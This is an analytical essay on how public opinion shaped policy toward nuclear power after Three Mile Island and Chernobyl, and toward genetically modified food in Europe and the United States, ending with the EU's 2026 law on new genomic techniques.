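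### Chernobyl and the distance from it

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and spread radioactive dust over most of Europe. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compared polls from eleven countries taken before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to further nuclear development rose in all of them, by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States, where it had been 43% before the accident.

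Hohenemser and Renn compared the initial rise in opposition in each country with the average radiation dose its people could expect over 50 years. The correlation was 0.82, so differences in dose could account for about two-thirds of the variation in that rise. A year later, almost half of the added opposition remained, and the correlation was still 0.79. They conclude that people reacted fairly rationally, in proportion to the danger.

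A correlation across so few countries is too weak to support that conclusion. People couldn't sense the radiation, so they had to rely on journalists and officials. Governments in more contaminated countries generally did more to protect people from contaminated food, and each warning about milk or vegetables also reminded people of the accident. The results would look much the same if people had reacted to the warnings rather than to the size of the dose. The results are still evidence against the idea that a televised disaster produces the same panic everywhere.

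Hohenemser and Renn also used research on Three Mile Island to explain why some of the new opposition lasted. People with no opinion before an accident tend to become opponents and stay opponents, while former supporters waver but often return to supporting nuclear power. If so, opposition should have risen most where many people were undecided, as in Greece and Yugoslavia, and fallen back most where nearly everyone already had a view, as in Finland and West Germany. Polls showed both patterns. A focusing event may therefore do more lasting damage to a technology's reputation when the public hasn't yet thought much about the technology.

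Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, questioned the same Dutch people two months before the accident and three times after it. They were more hostile to nuclear energy after one month and less so after six months. At the end of 1987, more than a year and a half after the explosion, they were more hostile than in any earlier round. Opinion can apparently recover after an accident and then worsen again without another one. The changes that people reported in their own attitudes were also only weakly related to the changes Verplanken measured, which casts doubt on polls that ask people how an event affected their views. After Three Mile Island, for instance, 42% of Americans told Cambridge Reports that the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference, but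 many in both groups may have misjudged its effect on them.

### News coverage, frames, dread and trust

The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed in the 1980s that the amount of news coverage affects public opposition to a technology more than its content does. When the press covers a disputed technology heavily, he argued, opposition grows even if the articles are balanced, because readers mainly conclude that there is something to worry about. The Harris polls of 1979 offer some support for this. Opposition rose when the accident filled the news, fell when coverage faded, and rose again when the Kemeny Commission reported, although nothing new had gone wrong at a reactor. But the commission harshly criticized the plant's owner and its regulator, so the content of the news could explain the autumn rise in opposition as well as the amount of it.

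Other results fit Mazur's idea less well. In France, 97% of people had heard of Three Mile Island and 76% thought it serious or catastrophic, yet opposition to nuclear power kept falling, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan or West Germany. In the United States, it grew most in the early 1980s, when no accident was keeping reactors on the front pages. Heavy coverage may explain short swings in opinion better than the lasting turn against nuclear power.

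In 1989, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear power since 1945. They looked for frames, the central ideas used to explain what an issue is about. In the "progress" frame, the atom was the next stage of economic development. This frame was so dominant in the 1960s that the press paid little attention when fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters also described nuclear power as a route to "energy independence". Critics used several other frames, including "public accountability", in which the problem was a secretive industry that nobody controlled, and "runaway", in which people could no longer control the technology itself.

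The "devil's bargain" frame combined both sides, presenting nuclear power as a source of real benefits now and terrible harm to society later. Many Americans described their own views in similar terms. In November 1986, 52% called nuclear power "not good, but realistic", while 23% called it a good choice and 23% a bad one. Gamson and Modigliani argued that people build such opinions from news, personal experience and talk with others, using frames as ready-made material, rather than simply taking them from the media. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* adds that Chernobyl strengthened the frames about accountability and runaway technology, since few American reports compared the Soviet plant's record with that of American plants.

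The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people feared reactors in particular so much. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly they seemed. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. The first, dread, is high for risks that seem uncontrollable, imposed on people and capable of killing many at once. The second, the unknown, is high for risks that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. Weart, a historian of physics, notes that in surveys of Americans and Japanese only nuclear war aroused as much dread as reactor accidents.

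Slovic argued that people take an accident with a dreaded technology as a sign that the experts don't understand what they are running. This would explain why Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, did more harm to the nuclear industry than many deadly accidents did to other industries.

Trust also matters, because most people need it to judge a reactor they can't inspect. *Nuclear reactions* reports that public trust in the industry reached a record low after Three Mile Island. In a study published in 1993, Slovic gave 103 students 45 imaginary news items about the managers of a nearby nuclear plant and asked how each would affect their trust. Bad news, such as falsified safety records, lowered it sharply, while good news barely raised it. The main exception was an item in which local citizens got the legal power to shut the plant. Slovic concluded that trust is much easier to lose than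 to gain.

The good and bad items weren't closely matched, though. A cover-up is a definite event, while a year without accidents is what people already expect, so the choice of examples may explain part of the gap. The American polls fit a milder version of the claim, since support partly recovered after the spring of 1979.

### How the atomic circle broke up

Public fear alone didn't change the law while the Atomic Energy Commission and its allies in Congress controlled nuclear policy. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call such a group a policy monopoly, and they made the break-up of this one a leading example in their theory of policy change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) summarises the theory. A policy monopoly depends on an institution that keeps outsiders away and on a policy image, a shared understanding of the subject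 that makes outsiders content to stay away. The policy image of atomic power was one of economic progress and technical expertise.

The monopoly weakens when the technology's image gets worse. Around 1970, scientists from inside the atomic program began to argue publicly about radiation limits and whether emergency cooling systems would work. Once experts disagreed, opponents could present reactors as a danger to health and the environment, and people with no training in physics felt entitled to an opinion.

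Critics then look for a venue that will be more receptive to the new image. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, calls this venue shopping. The United States has many such venues, including courts, state governments and rival committees of Congress. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take the environmental effects of new reactors seriously. Every such hearing or lawsuit produced more news about danger, which made the image worse and attracted more critics, who opened further venues. Baumgartner and colleagues call this kind of loop positive feedback, because each change makes the next one larger.

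At the end of the process, new institutions replace the circle that had been in control. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and a separate agency handled energy research and promotion. In 1977 Congress broke up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its work among several committees, some of which had no attachment to the industry.

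All of this happened before Three Mile Island, while polls still found about twice as many supporters as opponents of new plants. Neither the accident nor majority opposition can therefore have caused the collapse. Organised critics were the main cause, helped by disputes among experts. The accident's main effect on policy was to bring more people and attention to venues that critics had already opened.

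In *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, Delmas and Heiman (2001) present a simple model of part of this account. Nuclear policies can be placed on a line from 0 (most favourable to the industry) to 10 (most hostile). Congress prefers one point on the line but tolerates a range around it, because overruling an agency or a court takes effort. If Congress prefers 2 and tolerates anything from 1 to 3, a court that prefers 8 can move policy only to 3, since Congress would reverse anything further. If Congress's preference then shifts to 5 and its members are divided, so that it tolerates anything from 2 to 8, the same court can move policy to 8.

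The model explains how critics could win a great deal in court without persuading Congress. Its account of why Congress shifted in the first place is less convincing. Delmas and Heiman attribute the shift to public opinion and date the new period from 1971, but national support for more plants didn't fall until 1979. Pressure from organised groups, which they also include in their account, fits the dates better.

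*Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applied Baumgartner and Jones's theory to Britain, found that policy images and venues helped to explain the industry's rise and fall, but that the theory had trouble accommodating outside events and international influences. The theory also explains how a policy monopoly breaks up better than it explains when one will.

### California's law and the rules after 1979

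Critics of nuclear power did well in the states, winning more often in legislatures than in popular votes. In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against an initiative that could have shut the state's reactors. Just before the vote, the legislature passed a milder law, partly to make the initiative unnecessary. The law barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. This condition suited a divided public, because a voter could favour nuclear power and still think it reasonable to deal with the waste first. But no such disposal method was available, so in practice the law banned new plants.

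Utilities went to court to challenge California's law, which barred new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. Minnesota had lost in court in 1972 when it tried to set its own radiation limits, but California won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Although the justices agreed that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, they accepted that California was acting for economic reasons, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become a costly burden.

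After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences for about a year, then required better control rooms, better operator training and many changes to equipment. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. These measures roughly matched what people told Gallup they wanted. The share who thought the country should cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% just after the accident, and was still 55% in 1980. Few wanted to close the plants for good, and the government didn't close them. However, the Kemeny Commission and the regulator's own engineers worked out the details of the new rules.

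One of the new rules also gave state and local governments a way to oppose plants. From 1980 each plant needed plans for evacuating people within about ten miles, and these governments were expected to help write them. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning. The owner of the county's Shoreham plant finished building it at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially, and in 1989 agreed to give it up.

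In 1980, Maine voters rejected a proposal to close the state's only nuclear plant, Missouri voters rejected one to bar new reactors from operating until a waste site existed, and South Dakota voters rejected severe restrictions. Oregon voters approved a proposal that left existing plants alone but banned new ones until a federal waste site was available, and required a public vote on each new plant after that. Surveys taken beforehand had pointed to all four results, according to Rankin and colleagues. Mixed attitudes didn't make people's votes unpredictable when they faced a specific choice.

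### Votes in Austria, Sweden and Italy

Austria held the first national referendum on nuclear power in November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island. The country had just finished its first plant, at Zwentendorf, and 50.5% voted against switching it on. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents had a reason to vote no whatever they thought about reactors. He stayed in office, parliament banned nuclear power a month later, and the plant never produced any electricity.

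After Three Mile Island sharply raised opposition to nuclear power in Sweden, the country's parties agreed to a referendum. In March 1980 voters chose among three proposals, all of which would end nuclear power eventually. Two of them, which together won 58% of the vote, would first let the country finish and use twelve reactors. The third, which won 39%, would close the six running reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the final date for the phase-out. Sweden went on to double its number of reactors while planning to close them all, a compromise that partly satisfied both the support for nuclear power and the opposition to it. The first of the twelve didn't close until 1999. IEEE Spectrum reports that 82% of Swedes that year wanted the plants to keep running.

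In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on narrow questions about nuclear power, such as the government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town and the payments to towns that accepted one. About 80% voted against the industry on those two questions. Although the ballot didn't ask whether to close any reactors, politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power itself, and by 1990 Italy had shut down its remaining plants.

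In Austria and Italy, then, the effects of a single day's vote lasted longer than the opinions behind it. Sweden's parliament had set its deadline thirty years ahead, so the public had time to change its mind.

### Costs, demand and the end of American orders

The timing of reactor orders is the best argument against attributing much of the American industry's decline to public opinion. By Delmas and Heiman's count, US utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974, only 15 after that and none after 1977. Orders stopped while supporters of new plants still clearly outnumbered opponents, and before a majority objected even to a plant nearby. The usual explanation is economic. After 1973 demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and reactors became far more expensive to build. Between 1970 and 1989 utilities cancelled 134 units after spending more than $15 billion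 on them.

This argument is largely right about the end of new orders, but some of the rising cost had political causes. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. She blamed regulators for failing to settle how much risk society should accept, which left the same disputes to recur in case after case. A reactor took between 4 and 16 years to build, and during that time the owner paid interest and the rules could change. A small number of determined opponents could therefore raise the cost of a plant even if most of the public wanted it.

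France had a large anti-nuclear movement and went through the same oil shocks as the United States, but opponents there had fewer ways to block reactors. The president and ministries set nuclear policy, parliament rarely resisted them, and the courts gave opponents almost no help. France cancelled only two plants and eventually got more than 75% of its electricity from reactors, while the American share never passed 20%. Delmas and Heiman attribute the contrast to these institutions. Comparing two countries can't prove this, because France also had little coal or oil of its own and a single state-owned utility that built reactors to standard designs. But the comparison suggests that accidents or public fear alone were not enough to stop an industry.

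Public opinion probably mattered more after the orders had stopped. A utility considering a new reactor in the late 1980s faced a hostile majority, local governments that could obstruct its evacuation plans and, in some states, a legal ban. It also had little need for the electricity, so we can't tell from the lack of new orders whether opposition or low demand was decisive.

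## Genetically modified food, 1974 to 2026

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. The technique, called recombinant DNA, could make cheap medicines and hardier crops possible. Some of the biologists worried that a bacterium with genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could go on if the precautions matched the danger.

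In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into rules for the laboratories it paid for. Riskier experiments required closed-off rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a higher-security laboratory, and halted such work for several months. A panel of residents heard both sides and recommended letting it proceed with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Congress debated a national law but never passed one. After several years without an accident, the NIH began to relax its rules.

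Jasanoff (2008) points out in *Trading Uncertainties* that the biologists who had warned of the danger also supplied the solution, which strengthened their authority. They treated the danger as mainly a health risk, which laboratories could manage by containing the organisms. This approach was less useful once companies wanted to plant genetically modified (GM) crops in open fields and sell them as food.

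### Three patterns of judgement

The best record of European opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, which covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. In the 1999 round, interviewers asked 16,082 people in the European Union's fifteen countries about seven uses of biotechnology. People judged whether each one was useful, whether it was risky, whether it was morally acceptable and whether it should be encouraged.

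Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reduced people's answers to yes or no on four questions: whether an application of biotechnology was useful, whether it was risky, whether it was acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Only three of the sixteen possible combinations were common. Supporters thought the application useful, safe and acceptable, and wanted it encouraged. Risk-tolerant supporters gave the same answers, except that they thought it risky. Opponents thought it useless, risky and unacceptable, and didn't want it encouraged.

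Gaskell calls the people who fitted one of these patterns the "decided public". His figures for GM food are rather different when they include the rest of the sample.

| GM food | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Whole sample, 1996 | Whole sample, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
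| None of the three | – | – | 48% | 55% |

Within three years, the decided public went from 61% in favour to 53% against. This shift came more from falling support than from growing opposition. In the whole sample, opponents grew by only 4 points, while the two groups of supporters together shrank by 11. Even with no new opponents, the loss of supporters would have raised the opponents' share of the decided public from 39% to 49% (20 of the remaining 41 percentage points).

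About half the sample fitted none of the patterns. Some of these people had skipped a question, and Gaskell regards them as having nonattitudes. Others gave a less common combination of answers, for example that GM food was useful and acceptable but should not be encouraged. These people may well be ambivalent, so the decided public leaves out some of the people with the most mixed views. Most of those left out probably leaned against GM food, since the average answer on whether to encourage it was negative across the whole sample.

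Costa-i-Font and Mossialos (2005), in *'Ambivalent' individual preferences towards biotechnology in the European Union*, analysed the same 1999 survey and classed between 35% and 45% of respondents as ambivalent about uses of biotechnology. They found that ambivalence mainly affected the less supportive attitudes, which means that many apparent opponents also saw something good in the technology.

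Many supporters of GM food were uneasy about it too. Half agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 31% agreed that they dreaded the idea of it, although all the supporters had just said that it wasn't risky. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which probably inflates these figures. But 84% of opponents agreed that they dreaded it, and the gap between the two groups shows that the answers reflected more than this tendency.

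### Why people accepted risky medicines

Medical uses of the same technology stayed popular. Support for putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin fell only from 91% of the decided public in 1996 to 87% in 1999, though more than half of the 1999 supporters thought it risky. GM crops were less popular than medical uses but more popular than GM food, and the share opposed to them rose from 21% to 34%. Gaskell infers that people worried more about what they ate than about the effect of GM plants on the countryside, which many campaigners talked about.

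Seeing a risk in GM food did not determine people's overall attitude to it either. Among people with a decided view, 80% in Britain and 79% in the Netherlands considered it risky, but 53% of the British were opponents, compared with 25% of the Dutch. Most of the Dutch who saw a risk still thought GM food was useful and acceptable. These risk-tolerant supporters made up 54% of the decided Dutch public, the largest share in Europe.

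Gaskell concludes that people tolerate risk when they see a real benefit, and that the first GM foods offered shoppers none. Companies had designed the crops to resist insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers. Gaskell's explanation is plausible, but the survey can't prove it, because someone who already dislikes GM food will probably call it useless, risky and immoral. Low ratings for usefulness may be a result of the dislike as well as a cause.

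*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) drew on 55 group discussions held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. Ambivalence was the dominant feeling in all five countries. Participants liked the idea of using fewer pesticides or helping poor farmers but doubted that either would happen, and they saw company slogans about feeding the world as a marketing ploy. They didn't expect zero risk, but it bothered them that officials denied any uncertainty. They also wanted to know who had decided that GM food was needed and who would answer for it if something went wrong.

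The participants' reasons hardly changed over the year, although the public argument in Britain and France became much fiercer. This fits Zaller and Feldman's model, in which news can change people's answers without changing their reasons. But discussion groups are too small to represent a country, and these began after most of the events that could have changed people's minds.

### Slower change after 1999

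Opinion moved less in the following decade. According to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (2006), 58% of the decided public opposed GM food in 2005 and 42% supported it. Opposition had risen 5 points in six years, compared with 14 points in the three years before 1999, and the increase may partly reflect the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004. In 2010, on the simpler measure used in the published summary, 27% of people supported GM food and opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. The Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* describes a fall in support since 1996, with some fluctuations. Support in Britain, Denmark and Austria did not follow that trend.

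Meanwhile, optimism about biotechnology in general, which had fallen steeply from 1991 to 1999, fully recovered by 2005. Trust in the biotechnology industry and in the governments regulating it also rose a good deal by 2010. Support for GM food did not recover along with trust, so distrust was probably not the main thing holding it back.

### BSE and the soya shipments

Many accounts of the row over GM food begin with an unrelated food scandal, over BSE or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, after officials had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. In *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’*, a study for the British Parliament's science office, Durant and Lindsey (2000) found that a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food mentioned BSE in January 1999,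 and 13% did over the first five months of that year. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong confirmation that BSE helped to set off the row.

The count shows that journalists connected the two subjects, but not that readers did. The dates also limit how much BSE can explain. Supporters of GM food still outnumbered opponents in the Eurobarometer of October and November 1996, more than half a year after Dorrell's announcement. BSE may have made people quicker to react to the next scare. Participants in the discussions run by Marris and colleagues often mentioned it, but as a typical example of how officials behave rather than an event that had changed their minds.

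In the autumn of 1996, ships began bringing American soya and maize to Europe with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Soya is used in many processed foods, so shoppers could no longer tell whether they were eating a GM product. Earlier that year, two British supermarket chains had introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes, in clearly labelled tins that were cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well and caused little controversy. The comparison suggests that people minded GM food less when they could choose it and benefited from it. But the BSE announcement may also explain some of the difference, because the purée went on sale just before it and the soya arrived after it.

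Participants in the discussion groups wanted labels not only to avoid a health risk but also to boycott companies they disapproved of and to let doctors and officials trace any later harm. They also saw labels as a sign that the makers had nothing to hide.

The 2010 Eurobarometer gives a rough measure of how much a clear benefit raised support for GM food. Interviewers described apples with an added gene for disease resistance, which would need less pesticide. When the gene came from another species, 33% were in favour, 6 points more than for GM food in general. When it came from the same species or one that breeders could cross with it, 55% were in favour. The benefit seems to have raised support a little, and staying within what people considered natural raised it much more.

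### Campaigns and newspapers

Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food as the soya arrived. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, argues that the common market made such a campaign possible, because the same product reached every country at the same time. National debates about biotechnology had started and ended at different times since the 1970s, but from 1997 they broke out in most of the EU almost together. News of Dolly, a cloned sheep, added to the alarm in February 1997, and within days much of the press had moved from discussing animal cloning to discussing human cloning.

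Campaigns did not work everywhere, apparently because campaigners could exploit existing unease but couldn't easily create it. Seifert notes that Finland, Portugal and Spain never had a national argument on the same scale, and in Finland and Spain only about 30% of people who had made up their minds opposed GM food in 1999. From that year, Greenpeace and its allies tried to match their earlier success with a campaign in the United States, but they made little progress, even after GM maize that regulators had not approved for people was found in food there.

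Press coverage was most intense in Britain. In August 1998 the food scientist Arpad Pusztai claimed on television that GM potatoes damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for publicising results that other scientists hadn't checked. On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* published a letter from about twenty scientists who supported him, and GM food then led the national news for more than a week. Several papers ran open campaigns, and the *Daily Mirror* called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate GM food and thought it safe. Political correspondents wrote roughly a third of the news stories, and science reporters only about a tenth.

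In *The media and genetically modified foods*, Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) used survey data from before, during and after this surge in media coverage. People saw GM food as riskier while coverage was heavy and less risky once it eased. Their belief in its benefits also fell, but did not recover. Their trust in the regulators did not change.

This pattern could leave people less supportive of GM food even after their fear has gone. For example, a person might at first rate its good side at 3 out of 4 and its bad side at 2. During the controversy, the bad side rises to 4 and the good side falls to 2. Afterwards the bad side returns to 2 but the good side stays at 2, so a mild supporter has become neutral without being any more afraid. Gaskell's figures, in which GM food lost many supporters but gained few opponents, look much like this.

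Newspaper coverage can't explain the differences between countries, though. After all the headlines in Britain, opponents made up 53% of the decided public there, the same as the European average. In France they made up 65%, although Seifert reports that the popular press there paid the subject rather little attention. Most likely, unlabelled imports of a product with no obvious use to shoppers gave people a reason to object, and BSE, campaigners and newspapers made the objection stronger in some places than in others. The surveys are too far apart to show how much each contributed.

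### How supermarkets turned unease into a ban

Shops acted before most governments did. In Austria, the chains Spar and Julius Meinl declared their products free of GM ingredients in late 1996. The British frozen-food chain Iceland did the same for its own brands in 1998. In mid-February 1999, when GM food was front-page news, the other big British retailers promised to do the same. A month later, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer formed a group with chains from France, Ireland, Italy, Belgium and Switzerland to find supplies without GM ingredients.

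Gaskell says that British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients more to protect their position against competitors than for safety. A supermarket gained almost nothing from using GM soya in its biscuits, but it could lose customers who objected. Shoppers who didn't care would buy the biscuits either way. A minority who did care could therefore decide what everybody ate, and ambivalent people never had to make up their minds. No parliament voted on this, and the British government still firmly supported GM food at the time.

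The withdrawals also influenced public opinion. People in Gaskell's British discussion groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been right to worry and that shops had sold unsafe food for years without telling them.

Retailers then affected the law less directly. Chains in different countries defined "GM-free" differently, which threatened to divide the common market. Seifert reports that this pushed the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to set common labelling rules. The shops' promises also had limits. Keeping GM and ordinary crops separate from the field onward was expensive, food manufacturers didn't want to pay for it, and European farmers kept feeding imported GM soya to their animals.

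### The moratorium, 1998 to 2004

In the EU, a company needed approval for each new GM crop, and national governments voted on whether to grant it. If they could not agree to approve or reject a crop, the Commission could decide. The Commission approved a GM maize this way even though few governments supported it. Austria and Luxembourg responded in early 1997 by banning the maize, and France and Greece banned varieties of GM oilseed rape the next year.

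Approvals stopped in 1998. In the summer of 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any more until the EU had stricter rules. No law established this moratorium, but it lasted until May 2004. The countries that led it were mostly those with the most hostile publics. At the end of 1999 opponents made up 81% of the decided public in Greece, 70% in Luxembourg, 65% in Denmark and France, and about half in Italy. In the Netherlands, Spain and Finland, which did not join the declaration, opponents made up 25% to 31%.

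Public opinion and government policy may have influenced each other. The survey came several months after the declaration, and a government that bans a crop also tells its citizens that the crop is dangerous. In 2010 support was still low in the older EU countries with bans and tended to be high where farmers grew GM crops. Seifert nevertheless makes a good case that public pressure came first in most countries, because governments such as France's changed course after protests had started. He finds that nearly all of this pressure reached the EU through national governments. The European Parliament helped make the rules stricter, while the Commission's public consultation forums had little effect.

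The voting rules also mattered, because a handful of governments could hold up approvals for the whole EU, including countries where most people who had an opinion were content with GM food. EU policy in these years therefore followed the more hostile publics rather than the average one.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had broken trade rules by delaying approvals, and that some member states had banned products without properly assessing the risk. The panel did not object to the EU having strict rules.

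### Labels and national opt-outs

By then the EU had replaced the moratorium with a new system. A 2001 law tightened the assessment of environmental risks. Laws adopted in 2003 and in effect from April 2004 made companies trace GM ingredients from field to shop and label any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was genetically modified. Meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed needed no label, so food labels did not show the largest use of GM crops in Europe.

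Labelling was a reasonable policy in principle for a divided public, since people who objected to GM food could avoid it and the rest could buy it, but hardly any labelled food reached the shelves because supermarkets expected the label to put customers off. The Commission approved more crops after 2004, but almost all of them only for import, and never with the support of a majority of governments. In 2005 it tried to act against five countries that had kept their bans, but the EU's environment ministers voted the proposal down.

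In 2015 the EU gave up on a common policy for growing GM crops and passed a law that let each country ban an approved crop from its fields. Countries could cite reasons such as farm policy or land use and didn't have to argue that the crop was unsafe. By that October, nineteen countries had used this right for all or part of their territory. The law suits a continent where opposition ranged from 25% to 81%. Governments opposed to GM crops no longer needed to block them for everyone else, and Spain, which had grown GM maize since 1998, could continue.

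### Why the United States went another way

American regulators approved GM crops quickly and required no labels. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) attributes the contrast with Europe to how well campaigners and industry could organise. In Europe, public outrage strengthened the campaign groups, and the many levels of EU decision-making gave them several places to apply pressure. The industry split because retailers and food companies had different interests from the firms selling the seeds. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united, and a few federal agencies made the decisions, which gave critics little opportunity to influence them.

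Timing helped keep the American alliance together. Gaskell points out that the United States had settled its rules and planted millions of acres of GM crops before the European dispute began. American farmers and food companies would have had to give up crops they were already using, while European supermarkets could drop GM ingredients before anyone nearby depended on them.

Jasanoff traces the difference further back, to the 1970s. Leading American biologists had presented genetic engineering as precise and predictable, so US regulators considered only whether the finished product was safe. The EU regulated the process and treated any GM crop as needing special care. She also shows that policies varied a great deal within Europe and from one use of biotechnology to another, so describing Europe as cautious and America as bold oversimplifies the contrast.

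Bernauer and Meins count public outrage among the causes but don't explain why Americans felt less of it. Americans weren't enthusiastic about GM food: in national surveys between 2014 and 2017, they rated it as a health hazard at 3.2 to 3.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the worried side. By then they had been eating GM ingredients for about twenty years. This mild worry seems to have had almost no effect on policy, with nobody in the food business ready to act on it.

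Critics of GM food faced a closed system in the United States and an open one in Europe. Nuclear power had shown the opposite pattern, with American courts and state governments giving critics many openings and France giving them few. The number of venues critics can use evidently depends on the technology and on who has to approve it, as well as on the country.

### What Vermont's labels did to attitudes

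Most Americans told pollsters that they wanted labels on GM food, but voters rejected labelling proposals in California in 2012 and Washington state in 2013, after food and seed companies spent heavily against them. Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law without a popular vote in 2014. The law took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law overrode it later that month, though many packages in Vermont kept their labels for months.

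This gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of labels outside a laboratory. Opponents of labelling had argued that a label would look like a warning. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared survey responses from Vermont with those from the rest of the country, using 7,871 responses in total. Vermonters rated their opposition to GM food from 1 to 5, and other Americans rated their concern about it.

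| | Before the labels | After the labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.854 | 3.617 | −0.237 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.229 | 3.273 | +0.044 |

Opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points relative to the change elsewhere. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without labels, opposition in Vermont would have changed by the same amount as in the rest of the country. The two groups answered different questions, which would make a comparison of their levels unreliable but is less of a problem for a comparison of changes.

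Kolodinsky and Lusk's best-known result is larger, a 19% fall in opposition. It comes from a model that gives Vermont its own trend. Opposition there had been rising before the labels, so they assumed it would have kept rising and estimated a drop of 0.594 from that projected path. Dividing the drop by the predicted level after labelling, 3.077, gives 19%. Dividing it by the level expected without labels, which is the more usual way to express a fall, gives 16%. Neither figure is the share of opponents who changed their minds.

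Even the smaller estimate looks uncertain when the surveys are examined separately. Vermont's average opposition was 3.74 in March 2014, 3.78 a year later and 4.01 in March 2016, shortly before the labels appeared. It dropped to 3.47 in November 2016 and was back at 3.72 by March 2017. Opposition therefore ended about where it had started, and much of the fall depends on the unusually high reading in March 2016. Without that month's surveys, the relative drop shrinks from 0.28 to about 0.15.

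Opposition didn't rise after labels appeared, which counts against the fear that they would frighten people. It is less clear whether labels reassured anyone for long. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a label may give shoppers a sense of control, though they can't show this from their surveys. That would fit with Slovic's work on nuclear plants, which found that giving local people real power was the only piece of good news that did much to increase trust. According to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, Lusk also guesses that people saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine.

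If he is right, labeling could not have had the same effect in Europe. Companies in Vermont put the label on familiar products and kept selling them. European supermarkets removed the products, so shoppers there never got used to seeing the label on something they liked. The same requirement can calm people in one market and keep a technology out of another, depending on how sellers respond.

### New genomic techniques

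European law changed again in 2026. After the EU wrote its main GM rules in 2001, scientists learned to alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot or to add genes only from plants that could breed with it. The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques. In July 2018 its highest court ruled that crops made with new methods of altering a plant's own DNA fell under the 2001 rules. In 2019 national governments asked the Commission for a study, and in 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for these techniques. Governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), and adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It applies from July 2028.

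The law divides the plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a small number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced. These plants are exempt from most of the GM rules, and only the seed needs a label, not the food. All other plants fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and any country may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

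Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide can't qualify for category 1, whatever method is used to make them. Lawmakers thus loosened the rules for newer uses but kept the existing rules for these two traits, which were the main ones in the GM crops that Europeans turned against in the 1990s.

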